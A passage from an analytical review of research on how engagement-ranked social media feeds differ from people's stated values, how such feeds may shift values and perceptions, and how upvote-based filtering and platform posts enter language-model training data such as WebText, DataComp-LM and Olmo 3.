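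The near-zero tau doesn't fully support that conclusion. Sliders set at random would also produce a tau near zero, so the figure shows only that sorting by values is very different from sorting by engagement, not that people would rather read the new feed. Participants had just filled in the values questionnaire, and their task was to create the feed that best matched their values, which is different from choosing a feed for everyday reading. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that it would take a longer study to find out whether people would choose such feeds.

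The changes in the feeds' content are more informative. The next table uses the same measure of value strength as the earlier count of values in X feeds. The largest possible change on this measure is 42.4.

| Group of values | Average change after re-ranking |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +4.47 |
| Openness to change | +3.83 |
| Conservation | +1.31 |
| Self-enhancement | +1.27 |

Self-transcendence, which includes caring, gained the most. This fits the idea that X shows people less of it than they want. Self-enhancement, which includes achievement, gained the least. But openness to change, which includes stimulation, gained three times as much as self-enhancement. If people felt that X showed them too much stimulation, they should have turned it down, and the group's total should have fallen.

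The increase doesn't necessarily mean that people want more thrills, for two reasons. First, re-ranking by values favors posts that express any value over posts that express none, so all four groups of values rose. A post about volunteering abroad, for instance, may climb because it is labeled as caring, and also add some stimulation to the feed. Second, openness to change also includes self-directed thought and action, which people around the world rank close to the top. Those two values could account for most of the group's gain. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues could separate these effects by reporting the change for stimulation alone and comparing it with the change when a computer sets the sliders at random.

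People's slider settings matched their questionnaire answers only loosely. The correlation was positive for 94 per cent of the 47 participants, but it averaged 0.39, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in the settings. Some of the mismatch must come from measurement error, since both the questionnaire and the sliders are imprecise. Even so, a person's values in life appear to be a poor guide to the values they want in a feed. A developer who wants to know people's values in life therefore shouldn't rely on their feed preferences, even explicitly stated ones.

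Participants also had trouble recognizing the feed they had asked for. When shown their own re-ranked feed next to X's version, people who had moved one slider correctly identified their own 73 per cent of the time. Those who had moved more than one slider did so 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Reliable news and viral posts

The gap between what people want and what they click is easier to see in news. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia studied it among young Americans. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. Half the posts came from good sources, such as fact-checkers and science magazines, and half from poor ones, such as conspiracy pages and highly partisan sites. Participants then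 saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed.

Participants gave significantly more coins to the good sources, but did not react to them significantly more often. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy post and then getting many similar ones.

The study can't show how common this gap is. The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24, and the researchers had left out four candidates who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people who had one. The one-minute timer and the instruction to react instinctively also encouraged impulsive choices. The threshold for a gap may have been low, too. A person qualified by reacting to a poor source in the one-minute feed and later giving that category one coin or none. If each post counted as its own category, an even split would have been only 1.25 coins per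 post, so someone with no strong views could easily qualify.

In the interviews, participants arranged 15 Facebook posts into an ideal feed for an invented user, such as an undecided 18-year-old. These feeds resembled a ranking of the same posts by engagement less than randomly shuffled feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top. On X, the slider feeds were unrelated to the platform's order rather than opposed to it. The difference may arise because the researchers chose the Facebook posts as contrasting good and bad examples, such as fact-checks and conspiracy theories, while most posts in an ordinary feed are neither.

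Much larger datasets confirm the behavioural half of the pattern. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed more than 10 million posts from seven platforms. When the same user shared news from better and worse sources, the posts from worse sources consistently attracted more engagement. Because the comparison is within each account, the result can't be due to popular accounts sharing more low-quality news. The data cover only reactions, so they don't show whether readers were pleased with what they read.

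*People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* reports a survey of 511 people, representative of the US population by age, gender and race or ethnicity, about what goes viral and what should. Respondents thought divisive posts, moral outrage, negative posts, misinformation and high-arousal content were likely to spread but shouldn't. They wanted accurate, nuanced and educational content to spread, but thought it usually didn't. Their answers depended only weakly on their politics or how much they used social media.

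High-arousal content is the item in that list closest to stimulation, but it includes posts that infuriate people as well as posts that delight them. Respondents who reject it may be thinking of shouting matches rather than surfing videos. The question is also about what is good for everyone, and a person can sincerely believe that educational posts should go viral while still preferring surfing videos in the evening.

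A post can also go viral without much support. If a million people see a video and 2 per cent share it, it gets 20,000 shares, even if the other 980,000 viewers hated it. In *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) write that widely shared content is often not widely liked, which they call "the paradox of virality". They argue against treating what people share as their revealed preference. Even if everyone who shared a post did so sincerely, a high share count in training data is poor evidence of what the typical viewer wants.

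### Paying for everyone to leave

The studies so far take platform use as a given and examine which posts people want. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people want the platform at all. In experiments run in 2023, more than 1,000 American college students named the payment they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The choices had real stakes because the researchers could later draw a random amount and offer it to participants whose answers implied they would accept it. Anyone who exaggerated their price therefore risked missing a payment they would have accepted.

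Participants answered for three situations:

| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when other participating students are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students, including themselves, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay something for that | 60% | 46% |

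By the first row, the apps are worth a lot to their users. By the third, the average user would pay to be rid of them, provided everyone else left too. The two results fit together if it is unpleasant to be the one person without the app:

value of the app's existence = value of having access − cost of being left out

Being left out costs the average TikTok user the equivalent of $79 over four weeks (−24 = 55 − 79), and the average Instagram user $53. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for staying on an app they wished would disappear. Among such users, 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram named it as their main reason.

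The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, and participants still valued those when everyone had to give them up together. A general dislike of technology therefore doesn't explain the original result.

The finding undermines revealed preference for a different reason than the model of impulsive scrolling does. A rational student with full self-control could use Instagram every day and still wish it didn't exist, so it would be wrong to infer from their use that they value what Instagram offers. Yet this evidence is also a kind of revealed preference, because participants made choices with money attached. They behaved differently because they had an option that ordinary life doesn't provide.

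Bursztyn and colleagues point out that only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent for Instagram, chose to take part in the deactivation study. People who love the apps may have dropped out. The group exit would go ahead only if two-thirds of students at a university signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubts about the exit probably made participants appear to value the platforms' existence more than they do. The experiment didn't test which posts people would keep if the platforms stayed.

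### How far to trust the answers

The survey about virality is especially vulnerable to people saying what sounds best, because few would tell a researcher that misinformation should spread. Kim and his co-authors tried to avoid this problem by having participants choose for an invented user instead of themselves. But participants may then have chosen what they thought was good for the user, since people often recommend healthier choices to others than they make themselves.

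The answers to the tweet survey seem more candid. Participants who wanted to seem fair-minded would have rejected tweets that attacked the other party, yet such attacks were about as common in the timeline built from their answers as in the algorithm's. Platforms' experience also suggests that survey answers reflect real wants. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. If the answers were mostly posturing, feeds based on them should drive people away. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a redesigned Bluesky feed that amplified less toxic political content did not hurt people's overall experience of the site.

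Vague wording is harder to fix. The slider panel labeled stimulation "Novelty". One person might turn it up to get travel videos and another to get breaking news, and the system would treat them alike. Broad labels also make it easy to approve of everything. Participants could raise the sliders for caring, pleasure and tradition all at once, even though a feed has room for only so many posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that this hid some of the conflicts between values. Participants in the news study had only ten coins, so they had to choose, and their answers are more useful for predicting what they would give up.

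People can answer even a clear question differently depending on its form. Among TikTok users, 60 per cent would pay for everyone to quit, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram the difference was reversed: 46 per cent would pay and 57 per cent preferred a world without it. The two measures were highly correlated across individuals, so they probably capture something real, but neither percentage can be treated as the true share of unwilling users.

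The studies also had different results on echo chambers. Ranking tweets by people's answers reduced their exposure to the other party, while the ideal news feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. Much of this difference probably arose because Twitter users were judging tweets for themselves, whereas the young adults were designing a good feed for someone else, from posts the researchers had balanced politically. People may believe in hearing both sides and still not enjoy it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues see a similar risk of echo chambers in value sliders, since users could silence values they oppose. They suggest limiting how far anyone's settings can differ from the wider population's.

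People can also sincerely misjudge a post. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 500 people reacted to short arguments about political and social topics. About 1,000 others then read feeds assembled from those arguments by different algorithms, and reported their beliefs before and after. Readers often found the high-engagement posts interesting, insightful and high-quality, but these posts were more likely to leave them with polarized and less accurate beliefs. A developer who used quality ratings instead of likes would still have given high marks to many of the misleading posts.

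## What exposure does to people's values and perceptions

If a feed can change what people believe, it may also change what they value. A biased picture of human values would then become more accurate as people's values shifted towards it. A model trained on posts from the feed would describe the values of the feed's users fairly well, but the feed would have helped produce some of those values.

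How far the picture catches up with reality depends on how the feed responds to its users. Suppose that people rate achievement at 4 on a six-point scale, that someone who knew them only from their feeds would guess 5, and that people close a tenth of that gap each year:

next year's rating = this year's rating + 0.1 × (rating the feed suggests − this year's rating)

| Invented case | Measure | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
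|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feed always suggests 5 | People's rating | 4.00 | 4.41 | 4.65 |
| | Error in the feed's picture | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| The feed always overstates by 1 | People's rating | 4.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| | Error in the feed's picture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first case, the error shrinks by almost two-thirds in ten years. In the second, the algorithm selects from whatever people now post and exaggerates it by the same amount each year. Users' values therefore change more than in the first case, but the feed never becomes an accurate picture of them.

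A developer who only wants to know what people care about today could accept the first case. But to learn what values people would hold without the platform's influence, a developer would need older data or data from people who don't use the platform.

Both cases assume that people move towards the values they see, which isn't certain. A friend's holiday photos express pleasure, but someone who sees them might feel envious and work harder for a promotion.

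### Facebook's arrival in Europe

*Social Media is Shifting the Values in our Societies* (Uysal, Alavi and Bezençon, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that social media changes values. It argues that people on social media constantly compare themselves with flattering versions of others, feel inadequate and come to need approval more. People can win approval by succeeding in ways others recognize or by fitting in, so achievement and conformity should both become more important to them.

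Their first study compared neighbouring, culturally similar countries where Facebook caught on at different speeds. The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the slower country to estimate what would have happened in the faster one without Facebook:

effect = change in the early adopter − change in the late adopter

Facebook opened to anyone over 13 with an email address in September 2006. The researchers measured its early popularity by the share of each country's Google searches that were for "Facebook". In their example, that share was almost six times as high in Switzerland as in Germany. They took their data on values from the European Social Survey, which interviews people every two years. They averaged the 2002 and 2004 rounds for the "before" score and used the 2008 round for the "after" score. The data covered about 135,000 people in 15 countries, grouped into 13 pairs,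 and the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and internet use.

Achievement rose significantly more in the early adopter in 9 of the 13 pairs, and conformity in 7. Across all pairs, the extra rise was 0.122 for achievement (95 per cent confidence interval 0.082 to 0.162) and 0.099 for conformity (0.048 to 0.151). The survey's value questions use a six-point scale. If the researchers kept those units, the extra rise in achievement is equivalent to one person in eight moving up one point.

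The causal claim assumes that, without Facebook, values in the two countries would have changed by the same amount. An economic boom or a school reform in only one of them would violate that assumption. Interviewing thousands of people per country wouldn't fix this, because they would all have lived through the same boom or reform. Uysal and colleagues acknowledge that such national differences may remain. Some countries also appear in several pairs, so one unusual country could affect several results, but the effects held up when the researchers used only seven pairs with no country in common. Comparing the 2002 and 2004 rounds within each pair would help show whether the countries' values were already diverging before Facebook arrived.

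The size of the effect is a reason for caution, because it is an average over everyone in a country, including people who had never used Facebook. If a fifth of adults in the early-adopting country had joined by 2008 and nobody in the late-adopting country had, users' achievement scores would have had to rise by an average of about 0.6 points to produce the national figure, a very large change in something psychologists regard as stable. The required change would be smaller if users also influenced the people around them.

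Achievement and conformity might also have risen together because people in some countries began rating every value higher. Adjusting for each respondent's average rating would deal with this. Reporting the other values would also help, since a general rise in ratings would lift them all. The researchers tested only the two values their theory predicted, so we can't tell from the study whether people came to care more about stimulation or hedonism. Conformity conflicts with stimulation in Schwartz's theory, so if conformity really rose, people may have come to care relatively less about excitement.

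This also isn't a test of engagement ranking as it works now. Facebook introduced its like button in February 2009, so likes can hardly explain a change in the 2008 survey.

### Who changes, and by how much

In their second study, Uysal and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United Kingdom to spend five minutes on their own Facebook feed, their own LinkedIn feed or the BBC's news page. All 600 participants in the final sample used both social networks. Afterwards, participants answered questions about their need for approval, their values and how often they dwell on their own failings (rumination).

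On average, the feeds made no difference to the need for approval, which was 3.68 after Facebook, 3.73 after LinkedIn and 3.75 after the BBC. An effect appeared only when the researchers separated people by how much they ruminate. The next table shows Facebook's estimated effect on each value through the need for approval, compared with the BBC. "High" and "low" mean rumination one standard deviation above or below the average.

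| Tendency to ruminate | Achievement | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.114 | −0.112 |
| Average | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| High | +0.104 | +0.103 |

The effects at the two ends are of similar size and opposite sign, so they would roughly cancel out across a population. All four are of borderline statistical significance. If five minutes of Facebook has the same kind of effect as years of use, only smaller, as the researchers suggest, those years should move people further apart and leave the national average about unchanged. That doesn't fit the first study, in which national averages rose.

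The experiment also establishes less about values than about approval. The researchers randomized which site people visited but not how much approval they needed, so the link between need for approval and values is a correlation. People who already value conformity may want approval most. LinkedIn had no detectable effect, which counts against a theory about displays of success, because its users often post about promotions and new jobs.

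The third study was a survey of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom, 598 of whom sent screenshots confirming their time on social media. Among people who ruminate a lot, time on social media was linked to both values through the need for approval. Uysal and colleagues write that the link also held for people with an average tendency to ruminate, but their confidence intervals for that group include zero. Even among heavy ruminators, the estimate for achievement was only 0.016 for each step on a logarithmic scale of daily use, which means nearly tripling the time spent if the logarithms are natural. A survey at a single moment can't show whether social media makes people seek approval or people who seek approval spend more time on social media.

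In the University of Neuchâtel's *Les réseaux sociaux nous influencent profondément* (2026), Bezençon says that the three studies reach the same result by different methods. All three show that some people who ruminate may be vulnerable. Only the country comparison is evidence of a shift across whole societies, and its estimate is much larger than the other two studies would imply.

Even if the theory is right, people wouldn't simply copy the values in their feeds. A feed full of beach holidays, which express hedonism, could lead viewers to value achievement more by making them feel that they had fallen behind. The feed would then not become a more accurate picture of their values, because they would be moving toward achievement rather than hedonism.

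### Television, materialism and fame

Researchers asked similar questions about television decades earlier. In the 1970s the communication scholar George Gerbner developed cultivation theory, which holds that people who watch a lot of television come to see the real world as more like the world on screen. The theory predicts that someone who watches crime dramas every night will overestimate how common violence is. Decades of surveys have mostly found the predicted pattern, but the correlations are weak, at around 0.1. Viewing would account for about 1 per cent of the differences between people, and part of that could be because fearful people stay in and watch more television.

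Research on cultivation theory has consistently found a small correlation between how much people watch and what they believe. The evidence on values is thinner. Uysal and colleagues cite a 2005 article by Shrum, Burroughs and Rindfleisch that linked television to material values. *From social media to conspicuous consumption* (2025) reports a similar pattern among college students. Those who used social media more intensively cared more about what influencers' products symbolize than about how useful they are, and bought more things for show. This fits the idea that media makes people more materialistic, but materialistic people may also choose to follow influencers who display possessions.

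In their work on fame in children's television, Uhls and Greenfield studied the shows rather than the children who watched them. In popular American shows for preteens, fame ranked near the bottom of 16 values in most of the decades they examined, then came first in 2007. This is good evidence that the shows changed, but not that they made children want fame. The writers may have been responding to what children already wanted.

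### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Assigning feeds at random avoids the problem of people choosing the feed that suits them. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 1,206 of them had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

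| Share of users who… | Change when switched on (percentage points) | Change when switched off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Put Republican issues, such as crime and immigration, first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

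All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but switching it off had no significant effects. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current news. The change seemed to be concentrated among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. A small sample can't explain the lack of significant effects from switching the algorithm off, because that group was three times as large.

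Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arose partly because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. By the end, people newly switched to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never switched. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably found and followed accounts this way long before, and those accounts stayed in their feeds when the ranking stopped. The feed data come from a small subsample who ran a browser extension.

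Another possibility is that people who had actively chosen a chronological feed were different to begin with, for instance in wanting more control. The result held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured.

If the explanation about followed accounts is right, a developer can't recover people's original opinions by collecting posts from chronological feeds. Those feeds aren't ranked by the algorithm, but their posts would still come from accounts it helped people find, and from writers whose views it might have changed.

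The experiment concerned opinions about current issues, which change more easily than values. Someone who sees more posts about crime may rank it higher among their priorities without caring more about security in general. The algorithm also raised the share of posts from entertainment accounts from 42 to 52 per cent. The researchers didn't ask whether seven weeks of this made anyone value pleasure more.

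### Why other feed experiments found less

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run jointly by Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US election, found almost no change in attitudes. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes and knowledge didn't change significantly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For some, the experiment cut the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the rest. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. A third experiment removed reshared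 posts and also left polarization unchanged, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

Two later teams used browser extensions to re-rank feeds without a platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal Science in 2025, describes an experiment with 1,256 participants on X. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Some of the algorithms promoted posts that might appeal to both parties, and one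 added reliable news.

All five experiments in the next table measured how people felt about the other party, usually on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Time on the altered feed | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | No significant change in either direction |
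| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | Gap between the two parties' ratings 1.5 degrees smaller |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If the standard deviation of people's thermometer ratings is about 20 degrees, the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found is about 0.1 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size from Facebook.

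The experiments also changed different things. A chronological feed removes hostile posts only as a side effect, and it can bring in other material that offsets the benefit. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to the hostile posts by 91 per cent and changed little else. They also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, and about a third of the posts these participants saw on X were about politics or social issues. The typical Facebook user's feed was only about 7 per cent political in 2020, and reordering a feed with so little politics is unlikely to affect anyone's view of the other party.

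The Meta experiments with chronological feeds also tested only switching the algorithm off. Doing so on X changed nothing either. An algorithm may have most of its effect in the first months, after which people's opinions and followed accounts no longer depend on it. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment that gives this idea some support. People who deactivated Facebook, which removed the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm, became less polarized.

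Iyer lists further explanations from the researchers. Participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic, three months may be too short, and people are hard to persuade during a presidential election. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study period, so the comparison group's feed differed somewhat from the usual one.

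Some effects also fade quickly. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, and those with more hostile posts reported about 5 points more. The survey after the experiment showed no lasting difference in emotions. Values are supposed to be more stable than moods or opinions, so these results give little reason to expect a few weeks of a different feed to change them, though none of the five experiments tested this.

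### Misjudging what other people think

A feed can also mislead people about others without changing their own values. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote a political message, then asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the messages. Readers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported, and those who used social media heavily to learn about politics overestimated it most. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to believe that the group as a whole was angrier, more hostile and more extreme.

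People also confuse the number of posts with the number of people who write them. Lee and colleagues asked Americans what percentage of Reddit users had ever posted a severely toxic comment. The average guess was 43 per cent, about fourteen times the true figure of around 3 per cent. In an experiment, correcting this overestimate made people feel better and less convinced that the country was in moral decline. It also gave them a more accurate idea of what others wanted to see.

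A language model could make both mistakes. If it takes dramatic wording at face value, it will overestimate how strongly writers feel, much as general-purpose models found more hedonism in TikTok videos than human coders did. Training text also usually comes with no reliable way to tell that the same person wrote hundreds of the documents. Suppose 1,000 people use a forum, and 30 of them write a third of its comments, all boasting about their success. Counting authors would show that 3 per cent of users boast. A model that learns to predict the next comment would learn that a third of comments are boasts, which greatly overstates how many users boast.

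Changing real feeds hasn't yet been shown to correct such misperceptions. Stray and colleagues asked participants how much support they thought partisan violence had, and found no effect from the new algorithms taken together. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

These studies are also about anger, toxicity and violence. Researchers could easily extend them to the Schwartz values by asking people to fill in the questionnaire as they think a typical person would, then comparing the guesses with real answers. If heavy users overestimated how much others care about stimulation or achievement, and a few weeks with a different feed reduced the error, the feed would be a likely cause. Researchers could also give a language model the same task before and after training it on popular posts.

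### When posts change but values don't

False beliefs about others can still change what people write. Someone who thinks that everyone on a site admires success may post about a pay rise but not about a week of caring for a sick parent. Social rewards can also change what people write. In an earlier study, also cited by Piccardi and colleagues, Brady and others found that Twitter users whose outraged posts got more likes and shares later expressed more outrage.

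Ranking can strengthen the cycle. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a personalized ranking that rewarded engagement made its audience more polarized and led people to consume more extreme content. Each round of clicks determined what later visitors saw. The experiment used political content, but the same could happen with boasts or stunts if they attracted more clicks than other posts.

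This kind of feedback would make training data less accurate over time, because posts would drift towards whatever earned a reaction while people's values stayed roughly the same. A model trained on newer posts would then describe its users less accurately than one trained on older posts. A developer couldn't distinguish this from a real change in values using the posts alone, because posts about achievement would become more common in both cases. Private surveys could distinguish the two. If posts about success doubled while answers to the European Social Survey barely moved, people would have changed what they say in public more than what they care about.

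## Where engagement-selected material enters AI training and testing

A slanted feed can distort what a model learns about human values only if its posts, votes or reactions reach the model. Developers train models on posts directly, and have used votes and reactions to filter web pages, reward chatbot answers and test models' moral judgement. Some technical reports document these uses in detail, but many companies publish little about their training data, so outsiders often have to infer what a commercial model learned from.

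### From upvotes to a model of good text

An early case is OpenAI's language model GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained it on WebText, a set of millions of web pages. Paying people to check that many pages would have cost too much, so they collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). They took karma as a sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny" (quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*).

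WebText's three-karma threshold was low, and a link with 3 karma counted as much as one with 30,000. The filter therefore removed links that Reddit users ignored or disliked but did little to favour viral ones. The dataset contained the linked pages, not the Reddit discussions about them.

Later developers used votes to train a classifier that could judge any page, including pages nobody had voted on. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built one partly from Reddit answers:

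1. They took threads from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. They kept threads with at least three comments, a question score of at least 0 and a best answer with a score of at least 5.
2. From each thread they kept the question and the highest-scoring answer. If two answers tied, they took the longer one.
3. They mixed these with 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, to make 200,000 examples of good text.
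4. They took 200,000 random web pages as examples of ordinary text.
5. They trained fastText, a simple and fast classifier, to tell the two sets apart by their words and pairs of neighbouring words.
6. They scored a huge collection of web pages with it and kept the top 10 per cent.

In effect, the classifier gives each word and word pair a weight, and averages the weights across the page to get a number s:

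probability that the page is good text = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

If "think of it like" is more common in upvoted explanations than on random pages, its word pairs get positive weights. A page full of such phrases might have an s of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, while an s of −2 gives 0.12. A page can pass without being upvoted if it resembles text that people upvoted. Votes on about 100,000 answers thus helped select a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

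Li and colleagues compared several sets of good examples by training a model on the pages selected using each set. The score below averages 22 tests of knowledge, language and reasoning, where 0 is equivalent to random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Examples of good text | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
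| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2 is a public successor to WebText, so its pages also came from links that Reddit users upvoted. These pages were the worst examples for the classifier. A model trained on RefinedWeb, a dataset cleaned without such a classifier, scored higher, at 36.9, so popularity alone doesn't explain why the best mixture worked. The explanatory style of its examples is a more likely reason, but Li and colleagues tested the Reddit answers only in combination with OpenHermes, so the machine-written half may account for most of the improvement. They also tried selecting pages by another kind of popularity, keeping those on the sites that other sites link to most, and scores fell slightly.

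The classifier mostly selects text by its format. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), its good examples are mainly instructions, questions and answers on many topics, not encyclopedic or literary prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same sources and found that it gave many well-written, informative pages a probability of zero, apparently because they were news articles or otherwise didn't look like answers to a question.

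A preference for one format can still change the mix of values. If people express caring mostly in personal stories and self-directed thought mostly in explanations, a filter that favours explanations will leave less caring in the data. The same filter would probably also remove boasts and stories about partying, so it is unlikely to cause excess stimulation or hedonism. These are guesses, because the tests behind the filter measured what models can do, not which values they express. Scoring a random sample of kept and rejected pages for the nineteen values would show whether the guesses are right, with little effort.

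Stricter selection also raised the test scores. Keeping the top 20 per cent of pages gave 38.7, the top 15 per cent 39.8 and the top 10 per cent 41.0. Developers therefore have a reason to filter strictly, and if a value correlates with the classifier's score, stricter filtering changes its share of the remaining text more.

Other developers have adopted the method. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DataComp-LM classifier with a second one trained on synthetic and educational text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) lists the DataComp-LM classifier among those used to judge crawled pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a new classifier trained on r/ExplainLikeImFive, OpenHermes and two collections of chatbot conversations.

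The Olmo team used its classifier to decide which web pages to drop and how often the model would train on the rest. The team sorted pages into 24 topics and ranked each page only against others on the same topic. In one example from the report, the lowest-ranked 40 per cent of pages in a topic are dropped and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. Web pages selected in this way made up 76 per cent of the text in the main stage of pretraining. Upvotes for a clear explanation of one subject can therefore help determine how often a model trains on pages about another.

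We know this because these projects publish their methods. Li and colleagues point out that even companies that release their models, such as the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, describe their training data only in broad terms. It is reasonable to guess that some of them use similar filters, but these reports don't establish that they do.

### Posts and videos as raw data

Platforms have a more direct source, the posts themselves. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, quotes X's privacy policy dated 5 May 2026, which says the company uses "the information we collect" to train its AI models. ConductAtlas' *AI and Machine Learning Training Use of Personal Data* interprets this as covering posts, uploads and interactions. On that reading, X could train on what people wrote, records of what they liked, or both.

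Morris (2024), in *Twitter/X will now allow third parties to train AI models*, reported that from November 2024 X's "collaborators" could train on user data. Tech.co's *Musk Sneaks in X AI Training Clause* noted that users couldn't opt out of the new terms of service, which license their posts for AI training. In 2025 X barred developers who use its data tools from training models on posts, according to *X ai training ban posts*, a thevergetoday.pages.dev repost of a report from The Verge. The privacy policy still let collaborators train on the data unless users opted out, and X continued to supply data to its own model, Grok.

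According to the same report, Reddit had licensed data to Google, blocked other companies' crawlers, and sued Anthropic for allegedly accessing the site more than 100,000 times after July 2024. Tech.co reported that Meta was going ahead in late 2024 with plans to train on the public content of adult users in the UK.

These terms and deals show that companies have permission to train AI models on posts, but not how much of a model's training text comes from posts, whether popular posts get more weight, or whether likes are used at all.

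Companies that run engagement-driven feeds could train on their full archives, which are among the least filtered records of what their users post. A full archive is a less distorted sample than the feed because it includes posts that the algorithm showed to few people. It still over-represents prolific users and people who write for the algorithm.

Web crawlers are more likely to collect popular posts, because news sites quote them, other accounts repost them and fan pages archive them. Suppose a video transcript in which someone boasts about a sports car appears on 1,000 pages, while a post about visiting a sick neighbour appears on one. If every copy is kept, the training data will contain the boast 1,000 times and the post about the neighbour once.

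Developers usually remove duplicates, which undoes much of this. The Olmo team cut its web data from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion by removing exact copies, and a search for near-copies then removed another 23 per cent. Afterwards the boast and the visit would each appear once, but articles about the boast and imitations of it would remain.

The number of copies is also a poor measure of what people like. The Olmo report attributes duplicates to repeated crawls of the same sites, standard text such as page headers, and copying between sites. It cites earlier evidence that documents with more copies tend to be slightly better, but the team discarded the copy counts. It later repeated the documents its own classifier rated highest, based on how closely they resembled upvoted answers and chatbot conversations. That resemblance is also only a weak sign of popularity.

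Some Reddit material also reaches Olmo 3 after a machine has rewritten it. In a shorter second stage of training, 5.9 per cent of the text came from "Reddit To Flashcards", a synthetic set of questions and answers. Turning a thread into flashcards probably keeps its facts but loses most of its jokes and bragging, along with much of Reddit's tone.

### Upvotes as preference data

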